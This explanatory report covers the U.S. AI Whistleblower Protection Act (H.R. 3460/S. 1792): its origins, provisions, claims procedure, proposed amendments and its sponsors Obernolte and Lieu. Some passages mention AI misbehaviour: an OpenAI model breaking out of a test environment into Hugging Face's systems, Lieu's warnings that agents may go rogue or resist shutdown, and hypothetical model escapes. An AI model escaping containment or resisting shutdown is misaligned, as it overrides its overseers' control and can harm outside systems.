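# The House AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) and its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu

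## The House bill, its Senate counterpart and their progress in Congress

H.R. 3460, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is a U.S. House bill that would bar employers from punishing workers who report dangers from artificial intelligence, AI-related violations of federal law, or security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on May 15, 2025. It went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce the same day and has apparently stayed there since. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

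Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a companion bill of the same name, S. 1792, in the Senate on the same day. According to a Senate glossary, companion bills are similar or identical bills introduced in both chambers by lawmakers who share a view of a proposal and want the House and Senate to consider it at the same time. A companion lets two committees work in parallel and gives the proposal a sponsor in each chamber who can press for it. Companion status has no legal force, so if the Senate passed S. 1792, the House would still have to vote, because a bill becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text.

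### The OpenAI agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The proposal grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024 news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the terms would have stopped a former employee from criticizing OpenAI indefinitely, even if the criticism relied on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

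OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the provisions. That helped the people who had already signed, but it did not change the law. Other AI companies could still put the same terms in their contracts. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit can keep a person quiet even if the company would probably lose.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

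They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, they said, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company. Existing whistleblower law did not solve this, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

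The signatories wanted four commitments from the companies:

- no agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and no use of vested equity to punish it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organization;
- a culture in which staff may voice such concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who take confidential risk information to the public after other channels have failed.

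All four were requests to employers, not proposals for legislation. The bill that followed adopts only part of the list. It covers reports made to the government or within the company, but not reports to the press or the public.

Much of the connection between the legislation and the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter came through Grassley. In July 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally restricted what staff could disclose. Whistleblowers also gave Grassley's office a copy of their letter to the SEC's chairman, and the office passed it to the Associated Press, ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

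Grassley's staff spoke with OpenAI twice that month and requested records. On August 1 Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with three questions to answer by August 15. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language from its agreements, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities and whether the company had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. In the second question, Grassley presupposed that workers were asking their employer for permission to talk to the government.

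Grassley introduced S. 1792 nine months later. In June 2025 he said that AI whistleblowers had come to him wanting to expose wrongdoing. He also said, in the account published by the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, that companies could keep their nondisclosure agreements so long as people who saw wrongdoing could report it without retribution. His main Democratic partner, Chris Coons of Delaware, put more emphasis on the gap in knowledge between companies and outsiders. In the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), he said he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about their products' harms than regulators and independent researchers do.

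### The gap in existing law

Congress has protected whistleblowers in private companies one subject at a time, usually as part of a larger law on that subject, and no single federal law covers them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) lists these protections, including provisions on age discrimination, antitrust crimes, money laundering and asbestos in schools. A worker has to find one that covers both their employer and what they are reporting.

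Most private-sector workers fall under at least one sector-specific whistleblower law, but the tech industry has no such law of its own, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House's Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Tech workers may be able to use the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which deals with workplace hazards, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which deals with fraud against shareholders of public companies. An AI engineer who reported false financial accounts might therefore have a claim, but one who reported that a new model could help criminals shut down a power grid might not, because releasing such a model may break no law.

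Bullock and Arnold worked through a case of this kind in mid-2025. A company trains a leading model, and a routine internal evaluation shows that the model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if someone makes some effort to get around its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think users can easily defeat, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a charge that would hold up in court, but it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. If an employee confidentially reported the results to a government agency and the company fired her for it, she might have no legal remedy.

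Something like this example happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body.

H.R. 3460 would close the gap by protecting reports about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The Whistleblower Protection Act already protects federal employees who disclose such dangers, but it does not cover private companies. Railroad workers have a comparable right to report hazardous conditions. The bill hardly seems a radical departure, since it mostly extends a familiar standard to a new industry.

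State laws provide some protection for AI whistleblowers. When the bill was introduced, the most important protection for workers at the leading AI companies was California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only reports of lawbreaking. California has since added SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026 and protects some safety disclosures. Its threshold is high, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. The case for a federal statute is therefore a little weaker than it was in May 2025, at least for catastrophic risks in California, but just as strong for serious dangers below SB 53's threshold.

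### Sponsors, committees and outside support

| | H.R. 3460 (House) | S. 1792 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Jay Obernolte (R) | Chuck Grassley (R) |
| Cosponsors at introduction | Ted Lieu (D) | Chris Coons (D), Marsha Blackburn (R), Amy Klobuchar (D), Josh Hawley (R), Brian Schatz (D) |
| Cosponsors added later | Valerie Foushee (D), Josh Gottheimer (D), Josh Harder (D), Mike Levin (D), John Moolenaar (R), Eugene Vindman (D) | Elissa Slotkin (D) |
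| Committee | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Last action listed | Referral, May 15, 2025 | Referral, May 15, 2025 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), as introduced, list the original sponsors. The later names come from BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Both bills have bipartisan support, but Republicans make up a larger share of the Senate bill's supporters, at three of seven. The House bill has the support of only eight of the chamber's 435 members, six of them Democrats, and Moolenaar is the only Republican to have joined Obernolte. Republican support matters because the party holds the House majority in this Congress and so decides which bills House committees take up.

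The bill went to the labor committee in each chamber, rather than to the committees that handle technology, because it is labor legislation. Its official title begins "To prohibit employment discrimination," and a worker who suffers retaliation would complain first to the Secretary of Labor. Grassley cannot advance his own bill because he chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, while S. 1792 is before the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican.

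On June 10, 2025, 22 organizations therefore wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, and Grassley publicized their letter in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The signatories included both established whistleblower and labor groups and newer groups concerned with AI, among them the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Employment Law Project and Encode AI. They argued that insiders, rather than regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they build, often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. They asked Cassidy to prioritize the bill's passage and proposed no changes to the text.

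In December 2025 a whistleblower coalition restated its strong support for the act in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), but insisted that Congress must never trade the protections for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. By July 2026 some advocates also wanted a stronger text. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, called the act the first federal legislation written specifically for people inside AI companies who raise safety concerns, and recommended five categories of amendments.

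### Where the bills stand in December 2026

In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the proposal was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had enthusiastic support in both parties and no substantial opposition from industry. They added that passing any federal law is difficult and that opponents might still speak up. Eighteen months later, the bills have not become law, seemingly more because of inattention than open resistance.

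PolicySoup's tracker page for H.R. 3460, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. Its page for the Senate counterpart, S. 1792, also listed that bill as in committee in July and linked to no hearings or amendments. There are no known reports of a later hearing, markup or vote on either bill.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if a committee had approved H.R. 3460, it would have joined other AI bills waiting for floor action.

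House members have continued to pursue other whistleblower bills. On October 9, three members from both parties introduced a bill to protect workers who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. The announcement, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026), coincided with the release of a film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. The whistleblower bill that House leaders scheduled for the floor on November 30 was the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, according to Newsroom America.

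H.R. 3460 has less than a month left to complete nearly all the steps needed to become law. The Education and Workforce Committee would normally hold a hearing and then a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. House leaders would have to schedule a floor vote. They could skip some of these steps through suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate would then have to pass the identical text, which in practice takes either the consent of every senator or 60 votes to end debate, and the president would have to sign it.

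H.R. 3460 and S. 1792 will expire if they have not passed by January 3, because bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. Supporters in the 120th Congress would then have to introduce new bills under new numbers, sign up cosponsors again and wait for new committee referrals, though they could reuse the text word for word.

The protections could also become law as part of a larger bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The whistleblower section of the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which passed as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021, is a close precedent. H.R. 3460's ban on retaliation matches the one in that section almost phrase for phrase.

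## What the bill protects and how a worker would use it

H.R. 3460 and the Senate bill as printed, S. 1792, have the same definitions, ban on retaliation, claims procedure, remedies and rule against waivers. They differ only in their headings, which give the bill numbers, sponsors and committees. Much of the commentary is about the Senate bill, but it applies equally to H.R. 3460.

### Who is covered

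A covered individual is a current or former employee or independent contractor. An employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays that person for work. The employer can be any size and does not have to develop AI. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would count just as OpenAI would.

The definition of AI is broad too. It covers systems that learn from data, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and sets of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task." The term "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. But the part of the definition covering techniques does not use that term, so it is unclear how much the exception removes.

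Employers have objected to this breadth. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (June 2025) that the bill would apply to "just about any AI system" and might reach every employer that uses AI tools. It expected complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards that a worker thinks are insufficient and "other subjective concerns." It also expected companies to spend more on preserving messages and rewriting nondisclosure agreements.

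The objection has some force, because a retailer that has never trained a model could face a federal claim from a worker who complained about a piece of software. But the complaint would have to concern a breach of federal law, a serious danger or the possible theft of a leading AI system, so most complaints about software would not qualify. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill does not prescribe safety practices or stop anyone from releasing a product. Congress could limit the bill to AI developers, but that would leave out, for example, an engineer at a power company that installs an unsafe model.

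### What a worker may report

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. The lapse counts even if nobody has stolen anything. The system must be at or beyond the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so an engineer who found an outdated model on an open server could not rely on this provision. Bullock and Arnold think the definition covers algorithmic secrets as well as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Research ideas alone fit less easily than weights do, because the definition is about acquiring a system.

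The term "AI violation" covers any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. It does not cover breaches of state law. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed adding state AI laws to the definition. They were writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They point out that California, New York, Colorado and Illinois are moving faster on AI than Congress, so a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules might have no federal protection.

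An AI violation can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. For three decades, judges have interpreted the same danger standard in the law for federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. Bullock and Arnold expect fears of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify.

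Gitau and colleagues would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say are new to federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both a danger and a poor response to it, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill also protects a worker who *reasonably believes* that she is reporting an AI violation. She would have to prove only that she had good grounds to think the response was inadequate. The wording does create a timing problem, because the first person to notice a danger will often report it before anyone has had a chance to respond, when there is no inadequate response to report yet. Deleting the phrase would solve this, but a company that was already handling a danger well could then no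 longer argue that an employee had no reason to take it to Congress.

In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin proposes widening the definition to cover reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols. She gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. The change would give workers a clearer standard to point to, but it might also encourage companies to promise less in those protocols.

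The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints for the Labor Department. Its *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) explains how the department interprets "reasonable belief" in a similar law. The worker must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience in the same circumstances. A mistaken belief can qualify if it meets both requirements. The reasonableness requirement partly answers the worry about subjective complaints.

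### Who may receive the report

Workers may report to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they may tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or act. The bill also protects people who testify in or assist an official investigation. Gitau and colleagues would extend this protection to workers who help a coworker make a report and workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

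They would also add state regulators to the list of recipients, although the bill's current wording may already include them. The Anti-Money Laundering Act protects reports to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency. H.R. 3460 otherwise follows that act closely but leaves out the word "Federal."

The list of recipients excludes the press, the public and watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold consider this a sensible way to protect trade secrets, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also argues that the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests, while protecting more people and more disclosures than California's SB 53. The bill further protects employers by requiring that the worker's act be lawful. But it doesn't limit how much confidential material a worker may hand over,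 and a company could reasonably want Congress to settle that.

Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public if official channels have failed, or if she reasonably believes that they would be futile or that the danger is imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information. They acknowledge that direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in U.S. law. The futility condition would probably worry employers most, since a worker could meet it without first reporting to anyone.

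### Contracts and visas

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment and any other discrimination in the terms of work, including after the job ends. Workers cannot sign these rights away, and a contract cannot force them into arbitration before they seek relief. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that without a clause against such waivers, AI companies can neutralize a whistleblower law by having employees sign broad nondisclosure agreements.

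Gitau and colleagues think the clause helps too late, because an employee who does not know that her agreement is unenforceable may never come forward. They would copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from impeding reports to the commission, including through contracts. This is one of their stronger proposals, because employers could keep their confidentiality agreements and add a plain exception.

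Gitau and colleagues also point out that many workers at leading AI companies hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so they can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. A company that withdrew sponsorship to punish a report would arguably break the bill's existing ban on retaliation, but winning a claim months later would not help a worker who had already been forced to leave. They therefore propose that the Secretary of Homeland Security grant work authorization and a stay of removal to workers who make a credible showing of retaliation, for up to two years and renewable while the complaint is pending.

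### How a claim would proceed

Most of the bill's procedure for complaints to the Secretary of Labor comes from section 42121(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* (2023), which Congress wrote for aviation workers who report safety problems.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Worker files a complaint | 90 days after the retaliation |
| Labor Department investigates and issues findings | 60 days after receiving the complaint |
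| Either side objects and requests a hearing | 30 days after the findings |
| Department issues a final order | 120 days after the hearing ends |
| Losing side appeals to a federal court of appeals | 60 days after the final order |
| Worker may sue in federal district court instead | Once 180 days have passed since filing without a final decision |

H.R. 3460 does not state the 90-day deadline but almost certainly adopts it by reference. Complaints "shall be governed by the rules and procedures" of section 42121(b), and neither of the bill's exceptions, on notice and relief, changes the time for filing. OSHA drew the same conclusion from a similar cross-reference in the Anti-Money Laundering Act. Congress can set a longer deadline, as it did in an antitrust whistleblower law that uses the same aviation procedure but gives workers 180 days (OSHA, 2023).

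Ninety days is short for someone who has just lost a job and needs to find a lawyer. Under OSHA's rule for money laundering cases, the period starts when the worker learns, or reasonably should have learned, of the employer's decision. The agency accepts oral complaints and complaints in any language, and it may extend the deadline for someone who filed on time but with the wrong agency. It would probably treat AI complaints in much the same way.

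The worker would have to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action, meaning that it affected the decision in any way, alone or with other factors. She would not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Suspicious timing can be enough to start an investigation. If she showed that her report contributed, the employer could win only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

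This standard favors workers, and an employer might fear that someone who expects to be fired will file an AI report first. The department would have to dismiss a complaint that made no initial showing that the report contributed to the punishment. It could also make a worker who filed a frivolous or bad-faith complaint pay the employer's legal fees, but only up to $1,000. Gitau and colleagues would favor workers further by presuming retaliation whenever an employer acted against a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could prove otherwise.

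If the department found reasonable cause to believe the worker, it could order the company to take her back at once, and an objection would not suspend the order. Gitau and colleagues describe the bill's relief as coming only after a worker wins, and propose temporary court orders to protect her during the case. They seem to give too little weight to early reinstatement, though OSHA notes that some courts have declined to enforce such orders under similar laws. OSHA can also order a company to pay the worker without taking her back, which might suit an AI company that does not want to restore her access to its systems.

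The right to go to court after 180 days could matter a great deal, because the Labor Department's process would take 210 days, not counting the hearing, if the department used all the time available at each stage. The court would hear the case from the beginning, and either side could have a jury. The bill expressly applies the "contributing factor" standard to Labor Department complaints but does not repeat it for court actions, so a judge might have to decide whether it applies there too.

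A worker who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. The department or the court could add other appropriate remedies. The bill sets no fine for the employer and, as Luskin notes, no cash award for the whistleblower. By contrast, the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold.

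Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also want criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly retaliate. Either change would make the bill a much stronger deterrent, but could also end industry's quiet acceptance of it, which was in place by mid-2025.

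### The time limits for going to court

The bill bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the key facts. No one may sue after ten years under any circumstances. Gitau and colleagues say the later of the six- and three-year deadlines applies, but that wording is not in the bill.

Read literally, both limits apply, so a worker would have to meet the earlier one. The False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, has similar limits but adds "whichever occurs last," as quoted on the legal site JD Supra. Robinson Bradshaw's *SCOTUS Gives Whistleblowers Longer to Sue Under the False Claims Act* explains that this phrase makes the later date control. H.R. 3460 lacks the phrase, which supports the stricter reading.

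There is also a good argument for the more generous reading. If nobody could sue after six years, the ten-year limit would have no purpose, and courts usually try to give every provision some effect. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, has almost the same wording as H.R. 3460. Berger Montague (2018), a law firm, and the National Law Review's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Lawyers* both treat Dodd-Frank's three-year rule as giving workers more time.

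The difference is easiest to see with hypothetical dates. Suppose that a company retaliates in January 2027:

| When the worker learns the facts | Deadline if the later date controls | Deadline if both limits apply |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | January 2033 | January 2030 |
| January 2032 | January 2035 | January 2033 |
| January 2035 | January 2037, because of the ten-year limit | January 2033, already past |

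Congress could settle the question with three words, but the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department matters far more to most workers, because nobody can go to court without filing one first.

### A warning that a model could escape

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned, before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, that a model could get out of its test environment. Her warning would probably not concern an AI security vulnerability, because that term refers to a person acquiring an AI system, not to a system reaching someone else's computers. The term might apply if the escape could let an outsider take the model's weights.

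She would do better to rely on the danger provision and report specifically that this model had found a way around a particular barrier and could attack outside systems if it got through. A general fear that advanced models might escape would be a weak basis for a claim. Her position would be strongest if she had already asked her managers to fix the problem and they had refused. If this was her first warning, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

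The bill's protection would also depend on whom she told. It would cover a report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a manager with power to stop the test. It might not cover telling a friend on another team, and it would not cover telling a journalist.

### An outside evaluator

AI companies sometimes let unpaid independent organizations test a model before release. Suppose a researcher at one of these organizations discovers that a company misreported her results to a regulator. She tells the regulator, and the company ends her access to the model.

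She would probably have no claim against the AI company, because it does not pay her and so is not her employer under the bill. Paying her organization might not change that, because the definition depends on compensation to the individual. But if her own organization dismissed her to please the AI company, she could bring a claim against her organization, because it employs her and the bill does not require the wrongdoing to be her employer's. A warning given only to the AI company's staff might not count, since the provision on internal reports covers reports to people at the worker's own employer.

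Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They compare this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 also covers employees of a public company's contractors. The gap is serious because evaluators may see evidence that a company would prefer to hide. But companies that are not required to admit evaluators might admit fewer if ending a partnership could lead to a lawsuit.

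### An engineer with unvested equity

The value of "double back pay" is hard to predict because of how leading AI companies pay their staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Equity normally vests over several years, so an engineer who loses her job can lose far more than her salary.

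Take a hypothetical engineer who earns a salary of $280,000 and has $1,080,000 in unvested equity, which vests evenly over four years, or $270,000 a year. Her company fires her for a protected report. She earns $100,000 elsewhere over the next year and then wins her job back. OSHA takes such interim earnings into account in calculating back pay. Leaving out interest and legal costs, and assuming that the equity keeps its value, she might receive:

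| Treatment of the equity that would have vested that year | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Not recoverable | 2 × ($280,000 − $100,000) | $360,000 |
| Recoverable as damages, but not doubled | $360,000 + $270,000 | $630,000 |
| Counted as back pay and doubled | 2 × ($280,000 + $270,000 − $100,000) | $900,000 |

Her loss for the year was $450,000, so even double back pay would not cover that loss if back pay excluded equity. If she could not return to the company, she would also have to seek compensation for the remaining $810,000 of unvested equity.

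Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows workers to recover equity, but they warn that courts have called such losses speculative and that one court recently held that stock options are not wages. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, says the value of stock options is recoverable under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the back pay clause to remove the doubt. A court would still have to value shares in a private company, perhaps years after the dismissal.

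## Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu on AI risk and AI policy

Obernolte and Lieu are among the few members of Congress with technical training in computing, and they have worked together on AI since early 2024. Both want the federal government to place binding safety duties on the largest AI developers, but they disagree on whether states should be allowed to go further. Lieu has been much more specific about what could go wrong. Neither seems to have said much in public about H.R. 3460.

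### Training and current posts

Obernolte has an engineering degree from Caltech and a master's in AI from UCLA, according to *Jay Obernolte*, a profile by the technology policy think tank ITIF. He studied computer vision and natural language processing. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, reported that he was working toward a doctorate when a football video game he had programmed became a hit, and he left to concentrate on his company, FarSight Studios. HumanX, an AI conference, described him in 2025 as the only serving member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI.

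Obernolte has chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Science Committee, whose work includes AI, since February 2025 (*Rep. Jay Obernolte Named Chairman of Key Science Subcommittee*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2025). His other AI proposals include the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which he introduced in April 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The bill is meant to help the country prepare for AI's effects on the economy, according to his office's *Media* page.

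Lieu has a computer science degree and is a retired Air Force colonel. He sits on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees and is vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, according to ITIF's *Ted Lieu*. In 2023 he introduced H.Res.66, a resolution urging Congress to focus on regulating AI. He had an AI system write the resolution, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2024) called the first federal legislation written by AI. He also introduced a bill to study AI in health care.

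Both men will return to Congress in January. The Associated Press called the race in California's 23rd District for Obernolte, the incumbent, according to VoteWiser's *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

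Democrats won the House majority in November, so Obernolte will lose his subcommittee chairmanship and Lieu will help set the House agenda. If they reintroduce the whistleblower bill, Lieu will be in a better position to get it a floor vote. But neither man sits on the Education and Workforce Committee, where H.R. 3460 has been since its introduction, so they have had to rely on other members to take it up.

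### The House AI task force

Obernolte and Lieu's partnership began with the House AI task force, which Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up in February 2024. Obernolte chaired it and Lieu was co-chair. It had 12 members from each party, drawn from 20 House committees, and consulted more than 100 experts from industry, academia, government and civil society (*REPS LIEU AND OBERNOLTE INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN BILL TO ADVANCE AMERICAN LEADERSHIP*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Johnson said he and Jeffries wanted to ensure that America kept its lead in AI (*House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, Rep. Hakeem Jeffries's office, 2024).

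The task force published its report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations across 15 areas. It favored dealing with AI risks sector by sector, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package*. The agency that already regulates medical devices would handle AI in those devices, and banking regulators would handle AI in lending.

Regulating AI sector by sector relies on agencies that know their industries, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, which might help one user write a contract and another attack a power grid. By 2026 Obernolte and Lieu had both gone beyond this approach with bills that would directly regulate the developers of the most powerful models. H.R. 3460 also departs from it, since the bill would protect a worker who reports a serious AI danger in any industry.

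The OpenAI dispute and Grassley's inquiries probably influenced H.R. 3460 more than the task force did. In April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu included whistleblower protection in the American Leadership in AI Act, a package based on the task force's work. But the package also included bills that members had already introduced, so its whistleblower provisions are weak evidence that the task force recommended them. Only one of the task force's other 22 members, North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, has cosponsored H.R. 3460, although some of the others had left Congress before Obernolte introduced it.

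### Lieu on AI agents and shutdown powers

Lieu worries most about AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. In July 2026 he said that powerful systems can "go rogue," behave in extremely dangerous ways or even resist human intervention. He said AI could now carry out or control financial transactions, transportation systems and cyber operations. His office published these comments in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

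Lieu gave his reasons in an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), which began with the Hugging Face break-in. By his account, OpenAI's model had no malice and was "just trying to finish its homework." He found this more frightening than malice because it meant an agent could do serious harm by pursuing an ordinary task too hard. A person who gave a model bad intentions might do worse. He also concluded that smarter models would be harder for developers to contain.

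Lieu said that a boy sent out for milk with too little money would come home without it, but an AI agent fixed on its goal might in effect rob a bank to get the milk. In his own experiments, he had made a new email account for an agent he asked to pitch an article to the *Los Angeles Times*, because he could not predict what it would do with his real one.

Lieu takes catastrophic risk seriously but does not want to stop AI development. On CNN in September 2026, he rejected a temporary ban on superintelligent AI, arguing that societies have rarely managed to stop a new technology. He wanted companies to keep training their models to obey shutdown orders, however smart the models became. He said that if companies were going to build superintelligent systems that nobody could turn off, people might as well "go to Bora Bora and wait for the apocalypse" (Raw Story's *'Yikes!' CNN anchor alarmed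 by lawmaker's warning about brewing 'apocalypse'*, 2026).

His main proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which he introduced on July 23, 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

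According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

Lieu thinks the government's existing powers are too crude. On June 12 the Commerce Department used an export control order to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it judged their protections against catastrophic cyberattacks insufficient. He wrote that the government had improvised with a trade rule that gave it no option between doing nothing and a shutdown. The episode shows that the government can already act in an emergency, but it also supports his case for a law with intermediate steps.

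However, the bill has a significant gap because it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in started inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that Lieu most often uses to argue for it. His office says the bill addresses the problems behind that incident, but this seems true only if a similar failure happens after release.

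### Obernolte on catastrophic risk and national rules

Obernolte has also acknowledged catastrophic risk, though without describing how a catastrophe might happen. In July 2026 he said his FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models, would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. He wants the government to focus on the largest developers and require them to be transparent, undergo independent evaluation and promptly report serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

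Obernolte usually discusses AI's dangers together with its benefits, and he has said less than Lieu about which harms worry him most. He has long been enthusiastic about the technology, telling Bloomberg Government in its profile *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) that his "first love was always programming artificial intelligence systems." He also takes the risks seriously enough to propose legal duties for the leading companies, not only voluntary standards.

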